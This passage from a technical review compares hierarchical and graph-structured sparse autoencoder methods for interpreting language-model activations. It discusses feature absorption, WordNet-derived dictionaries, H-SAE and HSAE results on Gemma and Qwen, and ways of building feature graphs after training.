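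The stack is far better for editing, but the way Guo and colleagues ran the test accounts for much of the difference. To change "father" to "employer" in the flat SAE, for example, they switched only those two slots and left "immediate family" and "social relations" active. The higher levels still described the old relation, so the 0% for consistency was unavoidable. In TaxoSAE, the upper SAEs take the edited reconstruction from below as input, so their features update automatically. Guo and colleagues also attribute the failed swaps to the leftover parent slots. However, they didn't test switching all three levels of the flat SAE at once, which anyone who has the taxonomy could do because it shows which parents to change.

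The upper SAEs also don't directly affect the answer in a bottom-level swap, because the language model continues from the bottom SAE's reconstruction and the SAEs above only take it as input. They can affect the 84.7% only through having been trained together with the bottom one. A simpler alternative would therefore be a single AlignSAE with the 18 specific slots and a lookup table that maps "cow" to "mammal" and "vertebrate", so that the levels always agree. It might even handle some unseen animals, since Guo and colleagues found that the bottom level tended to classify pigs as cows and tuna as salmon.

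The stack could be more useful than a lookup table because it has a "mammal" slot that people can edit. It scored 41.8% on middle-level swaps, more than double the flat SAE's 18.3%. The researchers again edited the flat SAE at only one level, which weakens the comparison, but this result is the most promising sign that the structure adds something to the labels.

The need for labels is also the main drawback. Training TaxoSAE took 14,400 questions for Bio and 25,014 for Animal, or roughly 800 and 1,400 for each of the 18 specific concepts in each set. Templates make such questions easy to produce when the facts are simple. For concepts such as "sarcasm" or "legal negligence", people would have to judge real texts, and a full medical ontology has far more than 18 entries.

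### Atoms that come from WordNet

With images, researchers don't need to train slots. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) builds a dictionary directly from WordNet, so that every entry corresponds to a known link. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. The vector for a specific class, such as polar bear, is the average embedding of its training images, and the vector for a general concept is the average of its children's vectors.

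The dictionary entries, or atoms, are the differences between each concept $j$ and its parent:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \mathbf{a}_j - \mathbf{a}_{\text{parent}(j)}$$

The atoms along a path add up to the full concept. For example, "cat" is the sum of "animal", what distinguishes mammals from other animals, and what distinguishes cats from other mammals. If the atoms were whole concepts, the sparsest description of a cat would be "cat" alone, so there would be an incentive to omit the more general atoms. The same incentive causes absorption in an SAE. Defining the atoms as differences removes this incentive, because the cat atom contains only what the more general atoms leave out.

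The names come from WordNet's nodes, but what a difference between two nodes represents can be less obvious than its name. Nguyen and colleagues compared the atom for the difference from bear to polar bear with a set of text descriptions. The closest matches were about thick white fur, but also included "white cue ball".

The method describes a new image by searching down the tree. Ordinary matching pursuit repeatedly picks the atom that best fits whatever remains unexplained. Suppose the unexplained part of a dog image is $(0.5, 0.3)$, the corgi atom is $(1, 0)$, and an atom for convertible cars is $(0.86, 0.51)$. The car atom has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the unexplained part, compared with 0.86 for corgi, so ordinary pursuit would describe the image as a dog and a convertible. Hierarchical pursuit considers only the children of "dog" and picks "corgi". It also keeps several candidate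 paths open, so one early mistake doesn't decide the outcome.

On the standard image collections CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, hierarchical pursuit recovered the correct concepts more accurately than the other interpretable methods, and its classification accuracy was competitive. With only a few images per class, it also classified more accurately than those methods. The comparison somewhat favours hierarchical pursuit, because the score counts how many of the concepts lie on a correct path, and hierarchical pursuit can only return paths. But it also beat a method that walks down the same tree by choosing the nearest concept at each level, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the result.

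Nguyen and colleagues also report that in CLIP, the difference between child and parent vectors is nearly perpendicular to the parent, and they take this as support for their geometry. Part of this result follows from the way they built the vectors. If a parent is the average of its children, the dot products between the parent and the differences must average exactly zero. For example, with children at $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the parent is $(1, 1)$ and the dot products are 1 and −1, which average zero even though neither difference is perpendicular to the parent. Finding that individual differences are nearly perpendicular is therefore some evidence about CLIP, but an average near zero would be weak evidence.

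The fixed tree helps only if the image belongs in it. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every image fits one of the most specific classes, and they warn that a poor hierarchy can produce incorrect explanations. The method will still describe an object outside the tree with a path of class names from the tree, and the main sign of the mismatch is a large reconstruction error.

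## The case for learning the hierarchy from the activations

TaxoSAE needed roughly 800 labelled questions for each of the 18 specific concepts in its smaller taxonomy, and those concepts are a tiny part of what a language model represents. Another option is to keep the hierarchy but learn its concepts during training. Researchers who prefer this agree that concepts are related, but they want to learn the relations from the model's activations instead of taking them from a list that people wrote for other purposes.

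*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy, while others see it as a defect. If a small dictionary has one feature for punctuation and a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, the two dictionaries already contain a parent and its children, and only the links between them are missing.

A learned hierarchy can also include relations that no ontology lists. In one of the SAEs that Muchane and colleagues trained, a token about the creator of the Smurfs activated a general feature for words that sound like "pay" and, below it, a specific feature for "Pey". WordNet doesn't group words by sound, but keeping track of sounds and spellings can help a model predict text.

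Flat SAEs make assumptions about the data too. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that an SAE works only to the extent that its assumptions match how concepts are organised in the data. A TopK SAE, for instance, assumes that concepts differ in direction. If the concepts form a hierarchy, an SAE that can represent one should fit them better.

### Nested dictionaries and graded penalties

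Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the features of the smaller ones. As Luo and colleagues explain, training forces the smaller dictionaries to reconstruct the input on their own. The reconstruction error becomes a sum over the dictionary sizes $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

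The smallest dictionary has too few features to give every breed its own, so it does best with general ones such as "dog". The larger dictionaries can then add the details.

This also discourages absorption. In the earlier example, $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction for "dog", $\mathbf{d}$ is what distinguishes corgis, and a corgi text has the activation vector $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{d}$. Suppose "dog" belongs to the small dictionary and "corgi" only to the large one. With separate features, the small dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{p}$, leaving an error of 1. With absorption, the dog feature is inactive, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. The large dictionary has no error either way. Absorption still reduces the L1 penalty by 0.586, but it adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.71.

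This protection is incomplete, because a very common breed could get its own feature in the small dictionary and absorb "dog" there. The small dictionary also distorts the dog feature slightly, because tilting its direction towards "corgi" reduces the error on corgi texts. If a fifth of dog texts are about corgis and both dictionaries' errors count equally, the total error is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees. Luo and colleagues cite later work that tries to reduce this kind of merging in small SAEs.

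Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, change the sparsity penalty instead. Their EWG-SAE divides the features into five groups, and each group's penalty is half that of the one before:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\text{base}} \times 0.5^k$$

General features probably end up in the lightly penalised groups, because a feature that is active often incurs the penalty often. Whether this prevents absorption depends on how many groups separate parent and child. If "corgi" has a penalty weight of 1 and "dog" is one group lighter, separate features incur a total penalty of 1.5 on a corgi text, while a merged feature in the corgi group incurs 1.414. If "dog" is two groups lighter, the separate features incur only 1.25, which is less than the merged feature. But a merged feature that fits in dog's lighter group always incurs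 a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so the penalty alone can't rule out absorption.

Li and Ren report less absorption with little loss of reconstruction quality. They also read negative correlations between the groups as confirmation of a hierarchy, which is odd. If a parent is active whenever its child is, the two should be positively correlated. Absorption makes the correlation negative by keeping the parent inactive when its child is active.

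Both methods separate more general features from more specific ones, but neither identifies which specific features belong under which general ones. As Muchane and colleagues point out, the dictionary is still a flat set.

### A small dictionary under each general feature

Muchane and colleagues build the link into the SAE itself. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has a dictionary of general features, and each general feature has its own small dictionary of specific ones. The idea comes from a theory of how language models represent categories, in which "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. The H-SAE processes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ in four steps:

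1. Score all the general features and keep the $k$ most active.
2. For each of these, multiply $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ that reduces it to a few numbers (four or eight in the experiments).
3. Pass the result through the small SAE that belongs to this general feature, and keep only its most active entry.
4. Convert the output back to full size with a second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, and add it to the general feature's own contribution.

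The reconstruction is therefore

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}^j_1(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} \mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

A specific feature can't be active unless its parent is, because the small SAE runs only when the parent is among the top $k$. The tree norm encouraged this pattern, while the H-SAE guarantees it within each small dictionary.

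The design also removes one of the main incentives for absorption. On a text about corgis, the dog feature supplies $\mathbf{p}$ and its small dictionary supplies $\mathbf{d}$, and together they take up one of the $k$ places. A merged corgi feature among the general ones would also take up one place, so merging would not free up a place for another feature.

The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

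The vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the general features alone. Without the second term, these features might serve only to switch the right small dictionaries on, and would mean little themselves. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is a small L1 penalty. The remaining term discourages duplicates among the $m$ general features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\lVert ED - \text{diag}(ED) \rVert_F}{m^2 - m}$$

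Here $E$ is the encoder matrix and $D$ is the decoder matrix for the general features. The term is zero if feature $i$'s encoder direction is perpendicular to every other feature's decoder vector. In small trials, Muchane and colleagues saw no loss of interpretability when they dropped this term or the L1 penalty, but they kept this term because it results in fewer features that never activate.

The second term of the loss slightly favours merged features, since a general dictionary with its own corgi feature leaves a smaller error than one with only a "dog" feature. The general features stay general mostly because there are too few of them to cover every breed. This may explain why absorption in the H-SAE still rises with the size of the general dictionary.

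The extra structure adds little computation. The H-SAE has about 16,000 general features with 16 specific features each, or over 250,000 specific features in total, but it runs at most 32 of the small dictionaries on any input. For a vector of 2,304 numbers, scoring the general features takes about 37 million multiplications, and the conversions in steps 2 and 4 add about 0.6 million, or 1.6%.

### Testing the H-SAE on Gemma 2 2B

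Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. They compared it with flat TopK SAEs.

The H-SAE reconstructed the activations better than the flat SAE at every dictionary size. It also disturbed the model's predictions less when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. A version with 64 specific features per general one reportedly matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation. Some improvement was inevitable, because the H-SAE can use 32 general and 32 specific features at once, while the flat SAE can use only 32 in total. The result is good evidence that the architecture is efficient, but much weaker evidence that activations have a hierarchical structure.

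The absorption test used first letters, as in the "starts with S" example. A simple classifier learns to predict a word's first letter from the SAE's features, and the test measures how much of the classifier's signal a single feature misses. The H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

They also looked for duplicate features across languages. A flat SAE may have one feature for an English full stop and another for a French one, even though the language model shares features between languages. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and took the eight most active features on the last token of each version. To compare two versions, they counted the features that appeared in only one of the two sets. The count runs from 0 (the same eight features) to 16 (no overlap).

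| Languages | Unshared features, H-SAE | Unshared features, flat SAE | Shared out of 8, H-SAE | Shared out of 8, flat SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.448 | 9.772 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 8.190 | 9.598 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 9.372 | 10.938 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.748 | 7.170 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 7.306 | 9.038 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
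| Spanish and German | 7.476 | 9.270 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The H-SAE shares more features for every pair, but the gain is less than one feature in eight. Language-specific details may also have moved into the small dictionaries rather than disappeared. This could still help a reader, because the duplicates would at least be under one heading.

None of these tests measures whether a specific feature is a kind of its parent. For that, Muchane and colleagues rely on examples. A general feature for marriage has specific features for marriages, engagements and divorces, and one for question words has "what", "where" and "who". These groupings make sense, but they mix "kind of" with other relations, much as MeSH does. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford, which the researchers found under "Bay Area", is a place in that region.

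Another problem is that the H-SAE can activate only one specific feature at a time under each general feature. This suits dog breeds, because a dog usually has only one. But a general feature for airports had specific features for US airports, for the size of an airport and for the word "airport" itself, and a text can easily involve all three.

Learning from the data still relies on assumptions about geometry. In a smaller experiment, Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on Gemma's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model can produce. The features had coherent meanings only after the researchers whitened the vectors, rescaling them to remove correlations between dimensions.

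### Parents that change during training

Luo and colleagues use almost the same name, HSAE, for a different design. It has four separate SAEs, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and each SAE takes the same activation vector as input. Each feature in a larger SAE can have one parent in the next smaller one.

Training keeps each feature's parent fixed for 5,000 steps, then assigns the feature to the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own, and repeats. With 100 million activation vectors in batches of 1,024, one pass through the data allows about 19 updates. At each update, the 20% of features with the weakest match get no parent, because Luo and colleagues don't expect every feature to fit into a tree.

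Let $\mathbf{f}_{\ell,i} = z_{\ell,i}\,\mathbf{d}_{\ell,i}$ be the contribution of feature $i$ on level $\ell$, and $C_{\ell,i}$ its set of children. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE},\ell} + 0.01 \sum_{\ell,\,i} \Big\lVert \mathbf{f}_{\ell,i} - \sum_{j \in C_{\ell,i}} \mathbf{f}_{\ell+1,j} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where the second sum covers features that have children. It penalises any difference between what a parent contributes and what its children contribute together. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children at random, 5% of the time, so that the two become more interchangeable.

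The corgi feature in an H-SAE adds a detail to "dog", whereas each level of an HSAE describes the whole input by itself, so the corgi feature on a larger level stands for the whole corgi, $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{d}$. On a corgi text, the new penalty is 1 if the dog feature on the smaller level is active and 2 if it isn't, before it is multiplied by its weight of 0.01. This weakly encourages parents to be active along with their children. A reader can choose a level of detail and get a complete description there, somewhat like choosing between "epilepsy" and its narrower terms.

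The penalty works less well for a text that mentions a dog but no breed. The dog feature should be active and the breed features shouldn't, but that makes the penalty 1 again. It falls to zero only if the dog feature has another child for unspecified dogs. The HSAE therefore encourages children that divide up everything their parent covers, whereas in an ontology, a general term can apply when none of its narrower terms does.

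### How often parent and child agree

Luo and colleagues tested the learned links in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAEs of the same sizes and assigned parents afterwards with the same similarity rule. The table shows how often a parent was active when its child was, and how often a child was active when its parent was. The mismatch score counts parents that were active without any child, or inactive despite an active child.

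| Activations | Parent active, given child (HSAE / assigned afterwards) | Child active, given parent | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

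The HSAE does better on every measure, but its links are much looser than "is a kind of". If every child were a kind of its parent, every value in the first column would be 1. In Gemma, between a fifth and a quarter of a child's activity occurs without the parent, and in Qwen about two thirds does. Parents are still active with their children far more often than chance would predict, since about 50 features are active on each level and even the smallest level has 2,048. But a reader of the Qwen tree couldn't use an active child to predict that its parent is active. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the remaining misalignments and say it is unclear whether their method or the activations are responsible.

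The mismatch score is harder to interpret because, like the training penalty, it counts a dog feature that is active without any breed feature as an error. Most of the gain in this score doesn't depend on changing the parents repeatedly. On layer 13, a version that fixed the tree early in training scored 24.2, achieving about 80% of the improvement from 36.1 to 21.3. Forcing every feature to have a parent gave 24.0, and allowing at most two children gave 22.8. It made almost no difference whether parents were chosen by encoder vectors, decoder vectors or how often features were active together.

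The four levels, when treated as ordinary SAEs, were about as good as their flat counterparts. The largest explained 71.0% of the variance, compared with 71.2% for the flat SAE. Absorption improved most on the largest level, where the absorbed fraction was 7.8%, compared with 15.6% for the flat SAE. The smallest level had slightly worse absorption than its flat counterpart.

Scores for automated interpretability, in which a language model explains the features and the test checks its explanations, were mixed:

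| Features | HSAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| 4,096 | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| 8,192 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| 16,384 | 0.869 | 0.861 |

So the tree didn't make individual features much easier or harder to explain. Any gain in readability would have to come from the links.

The drop in absorption may not require a tree either. *C²R* (accepted at ICML 2026) penalises features with similar directions when they are active together across a batch of inputs, and it reduces splitting and absorption without using parents or levels. In the corgi example, the merged corgi direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "dog", while the separate offset $\mathbf{d}$ has a similarity of zero, so the penalty would presumably apply to the merged feature but not the separate one.

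### Graphs of neurons and graphs of sentences

Other methods impose a graph without parents and children. Most use the Laplacian penalty, which pulls linked entries together, so what they can reveal depends on which entries the graph links.

*Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (2018), which predates SAEs for language models, arranges the units of a layer in a grid or a tree before training and penalises differences in activation between neighbours. The researchers choose the graph but don't decide in advance what any unit should represent.

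Yeon and colleagues build a graph from the language model by linking neurons that tend to be active together. Their graph-regularised SAE (GSAE) smooths each decoder vector over this graph, so linked neurons get similar weights within the same feature. If the first two neurons are linked, for example, the penalty is 0 for a decoder vector of $(0.71, 0.71)$ and 1 for $(1, 0)$. They argue that behaviours such as refusing a harmful request depend on patterns spread over many neurons, which an ordinary SAE captures poorly.

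In steering experiments with the resulting features, the graph penalty made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, while refusals of harmless requests stayed rare. The improvement remained when the penalty was the only difference between the systems compared, so the graph seems to help with control. But the graph links neurons, not features, so readers can't use it to see which features are related.

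*From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, part of a LessWrong series on structured priors for SAEs, is the least clear about where its graph comes from. Its formula links features to one another, but in its GPT-2 experiment the graph links each sentence to its 256 nearest neighbours according to E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Applied to sentences, such a penalty would make similar sentences activate similar features, which is different from linking related features. This may be one reason why the version with the graph recovered the neighbours hardly any better than the one without.

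The post concludes that a graph penalty can replace L1 as a source of sparsity, which is a generous reading of its results. The average activation frequency was 15% with the graph penalty, compared with 7% with L1. The graph penalty left 85% of the features never active, and L1 left 93%. The post also proposes "Ladder SAEs", which would divide one layer's activations into coarse and fine features, but gives no results for them.

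### Priors in variational SAEs

The same series derives its graph penalty from a variational SAE. For each feature, the encoder of such an SAE produces a mean and a variance and then draws the activation at random from that distribution. The loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a chosen prior. If the prior has covariance $\Sigma_p$ and there is no random draw, the part that depends on the means $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is

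$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \boldsymbol{\mu}^\top \Sigma_p^{-1} \boldsymbol{\mu}$$

A graph prior sets $\Sigma_p^{-1}$ from the Laplacian. A block prior divides the features into groups and correlates those within each group. The series proposes blocks because its earlier posts found that related concepts have similar representations.

Suppose "dog" and "corgi" share a block with a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1. On a corgi text, the prior's penalty is 0.56 for two separate features active at 1 and 2.78 for a merged feature active at $\sqrt{2}$, so the prior strongly discourages absorption. But on a greyhound text with "dog" active at 1, the penalty is 1.39 if "corgi" is correctly inactive and only 0.50 if it is active at 0.8. A block prior is symmetric, like the Laplacian penalty on activations, so it penalises some correct behaviour.

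The published tests in the series mostly concern a simpler prior, in which all features are independent and have the same variance. In the GPT-2 experiment, a model with this prior explained only 68.7% of the variance, compared with about 94% for L1, and its median feature was active on 87% of inputs. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the same prior in TopK SAEs for a one-layer language model, hoping that the random draws would push features apart and so organise them better. The variational SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, had many more unused features and seemed slightly less interpretable on inspection.

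Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, explain much of this failure with more careful experiments, most with 13 training runs per setting. With the variance fixed, their software made no random draws, and the KL term became a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2$. After they matched five implementation details, such as how training starts, they found no difference between the variational SAE and a TopK SAE with this penalty.

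The penalty doesn't favour general features either. If one feature carries a component of strength $c$, its squared activation is $c^2$, but if two identical features share the component equally, their squared activations sum to only $c^2/2$. The penalty therefore encourages duplicates, which make the features harder to read.

With the random draws switched on, reconstructions explained 35% of the variance at the setting they studied most closely without a KL penalty, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE. The noise is added before TopK selects the features, and the smallest amount the software allowed was at least 80 times the typical gap between the last feature selected and the first left out. Features are useless to a reader if they change from one pass to the next. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of features with an overlap of 0.109 (the number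 of shared features divided by the number in either set), barely above the 0.067 expected by chance.

These null results are evidence against adding noise and an independent Gaussian prior to a TopK SAE. They provide little evidence about graph or block priors, because the tested prior contains no relations between features.

### Naming and checking a learned tree

The methods that learn a tree fix its shape in advance, and training decides what the nodes represent. An H-SAE always has two levels, with the same number of specific features under every general one. In an HSAE, each level has twice as many features as the last and 80% of them get a parent, so a feature has 1.6 children on average, regardless of how many subtypes concepts really have. With WordNet or MeSH, people have already chosen the concepts and links, and we have to find out whether the model has anything that corresponds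 to them.

An HSAE would produce a tree even if the activations had no hierarchy, because its update rule gives most features a parent whether or not a good one exists. The tree is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy, and somebody has to name its nodes and check its links. Luo and colleagues' four-level HSAE has about 23,000 links, and an H-SAE with 250,000 specific features has ten times as many.

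The examples that Luo and colleagues labelled by hand are encouraging. A feature for time has children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily one has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day" and for parts of the day such as "morning". But in another branch, science and technology leads to scientific disciplines, which has children for names such as "biology" and for words containing "science". That last step is based partly on spelling, while the earlier ones are based on meaning, so a reader who has understood the upper levels can't be sure what kind of distinction comes next. Luo and colleagues also warn that the labels oversimplify what the features respond to.

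To check links in bulk, they gave a language model, Qwen3-Max, texts that activated each of two linked features and asked whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. It accepted more of the HSAE's links than of those assigned afterwards. The test is useful but lenient. They didn't tell the model which feature was supposed to be the parent, so a reversed link would also pass. Ten of the fifteen texts for each feature are its strongest examples, which would rarely reveal that a dog feature is inactive on corgis. And without a control that pairs children with random parents, we don't know how often the model would accept a meaningless link.

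Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose a stricter standard for individual features. They model text as the product of hidden concepts and show that, under certain conditions, training a model to predict the next token gives it a representation of approximately this form:

$$\mathbf{r} \approx M\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the representation, $M$ is a fixed matrix and $\mathbf{v}$ is a constant. The vector $\mathbf{q}$ lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the preceding text. If this relation holds, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples should detect a concept from the representation, and its performance is an upper bound on that of an SAE feature meant to capture the same concept. Checking a learned hierarchy this way again requires labels, but only for a sample of the concepts.

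Liu and colleagues also try SAEs with structured sparsity to get closer to that bound, and they describe this attempt as an early exploration. Their theory allows any pattern of causal links between concepts, and they object that an earlier theory built around hierarchies may miss other structures in text. If they are right, a method that can only return a tree will sometimes put a feature under a parent when the two are related in some other way.

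## The case for a flat dictionary organised after training

Correcting a hierarchy that is part of the training loss requires retraining the SAE. Some researchers therefore train a flat SAE and add relations between its features afterwards. On this view, the SAE only has to find directions that reconstruct the activations, and readability depends on how people describe those directions. For example, knowing that corgis are dogs can help a reader even if the loss didn't include that relation.

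Anyone can replace a graph drawn over a finished dictionary, or keep several for different purposes. A poor graph may mislead a reader, but it can't distort what the SAE has learned. This approach also works with existing dictionaries, such as those in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of flat SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

### Selecting the features for one subject

One sentence can activate thousands of features, many of them for punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) therefore selected the features that matter for one subject before drawing any links. They used two Gemma Scope SAEs, one for layer 20 and one for layer 21, each with about 65,000 features. They used a biology textbook, with textbooks on modern history and geology for contrast.

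A first pass drops features that are hardly active in the biology book. It ranks the rest by how much more active they are there than in the other two books, and by how concentrated their activity is in particular subchapters. An automated judge is then given the descriptions of the top 30,000 features, along with sentences from all three books. For each feature, it checks whether the described concept is visible in the biology sentences, whether it belongs to biology or is incidental, and whether it fits the biology text better than the text from the other two books.

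The remaining features are readable partly because the others were filtered out. Features with no description, or with one that concerns only the surface form of words, are removed before the judge evaluates them, whatever they do in the model. The resulting map covers only the part of the dictionary that people can already name.

### Two graphs and their labels

The co-occurrence graph links features that tend to be active in the same sentences. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold based on that feature's usual activity. If $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences containing both features, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers containing each one, the weight of the link is their Jaccard similarity:

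$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

Each feature keeps only its strongest links. The same calculation for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters gives coarser versions of the graph.

This measure suits topics better than hierarchies. If "dog" is present in 100 sentences and "corgi" in 20 of them, the weight between them is only 0.2, even though every corgi sentence is also a dog sentence. Two features that are each present in 30 sentences, and share 20 of them, have a weight of 0.5. The measure is also symmetric, so it doesn't indicate which concept is more general.

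The mechanism graph shows how features in layer 20 may contribute to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts how the activation vector changes from one layer to the next. Each transcoder unit has a read vector, which determines what activates it, and a write vector, which it adds to the activations. Winnicki and colleagues make these vectors readable by comparing them with the SAE features on either side. For a chosen sentence, the link from feature $a$ to feature $b$ has the weight

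$$F_{ab} = \sum_i \sum_k g_{ia}\, A_{ak}\, t_{ik}\, G_{bk}\, g'_{ib}$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens and $k$ over the transcoder units. The gates $g_{ia}$ and $g'_{ib}$ are 1 if the features are active on the token and 0 otherwise, and $t_{ik}$ is the unit's activation. $A_{ak}$ is the dot product of feature $a$'s decoder vector with the read vector, and $G_{bk}$ is the dot product of the write vector with feature $b$'s encoder vector. Negative products count as zero. If $A_{ak} = 0.6$, $t_{ik} = 2$ and $G_{bk} = 0.5$, the unit adds 0.6 to the link when both features are active, and nothing otherwise.

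A high weight means that a pathway exists and all its parts are active. It doesn't establish that switching off feature $a$ would weaken feature $b$, and Winnicki and colleagues don't present the links as the model's unique causal structure. Setting negative products to zero also hides any case where one concept suppresses another.

The weights alone don't show how two concepts are related, so an automated labeller adds a short phrase to each link. For the co-occurrence graph, it compares sentences where both features are active with sentences where only one is. It checks that both concepts occur in the shared sentences, then proposes a relation. A further check rejects phrases that are generic or just repeat the features' descriptions. In one case, a feature described as "yellow" had a link to "national parks". The shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, a connection that an ontology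 of colours would not contain.

Even for one sentence, a mechanism graph can be too dense to read. Winnicki and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree according to their written descriptions, and collapse a branch into a single node if no active link joins two of its members. Errors in the descriptions become errors in the tree. For example, a "dog" feature that is inactive on corgis would have the same place in the tree as one that works properly.

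### How well the graph follows a biology textbook

Winnicki and colleagues evaluated the co-occurrence graph by comparing it with the book's table of contents. On a map of the graph, the features active in the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system occupy different regions. Four subchapters on the respiratory system overlap, but each has its own peak.

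| Graph built from | Chapter alignment | Subchapter alignment | Link weight within one chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2.005 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| Paragraphs | 2.190 | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Subchapters | 1.109 | 0.226 | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Chapters | 0.995 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.983 |

Alignment is a scaled measure of how much information the graph's groups give about the book's divisions, and it can exceed 1. The distance ratio is the average distance between features from the same chapter divided by the average distance between features from different chapters. In the sentence graph, 87% of the link weight joins features from the same chapter, but features from the same chapter are on average only about 17% closer together than features from different chapters.

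The match is less surprising than it looks because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular subchapters, as Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge. Two features active in the same sentence are also necessarily active in the same chapter. A graph of the textbook's own words would probably follow the chapters too, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the order comes from the language model. The evidence for the readability of single sentences consists of worked examples, with no test of whether people understood them.

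### Removing indirect links

Co-occurrence also links features that have no direct relation. Suppose the activations of "corgi" and "kennel" each have a correlation of 0.5 with "dog" and 0.25 with each other. If "corgi" and "kennel" correlate only because both accompany "dog", a reader would be better off without a link between them. A conditional dependence graph links two features only if one still helps to predict the other once the remaining features are known.

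*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, estimates such graphs in three stages. Screening narrows the possible neighbours of each feature, which is necessary because a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. Nodewise LASSO then predicts each feature $j$ from its set of candidates $N_j$, using a regression with an L1 penalty. In its usual form, it minimises

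$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(z_{tj} - \sum_{i \in N_j}\beta_{ji}\,z_{ti}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i \in N_j}|\beta_{ji}|$$

over $n$ samples, and a link remains where the coefficient $\beta_{ji}$ is not zero. In the example, a regression of "corgi" on the other two features gives "dog" a coefficient of 0.5 and "kennel" a coefficient of exactly 0, even before the penalty. The last stage, null calibration, estimates how many links would appear by chance and keeps those that recur more often than that.

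An earlier proof of concept with Gemma 2 27B shows why calibration matters. It repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of web text, and on matching samples with each feature's activations shuffled. About 205,000 links appeared at least once in the real data, but chance would have produced about 196,000. Of the 57,047 links that appeared at least twice, chance would account for only about 2,000. Only 302 links appeared in all 30 samples, and they formed small groups, most of them grammatical, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be".

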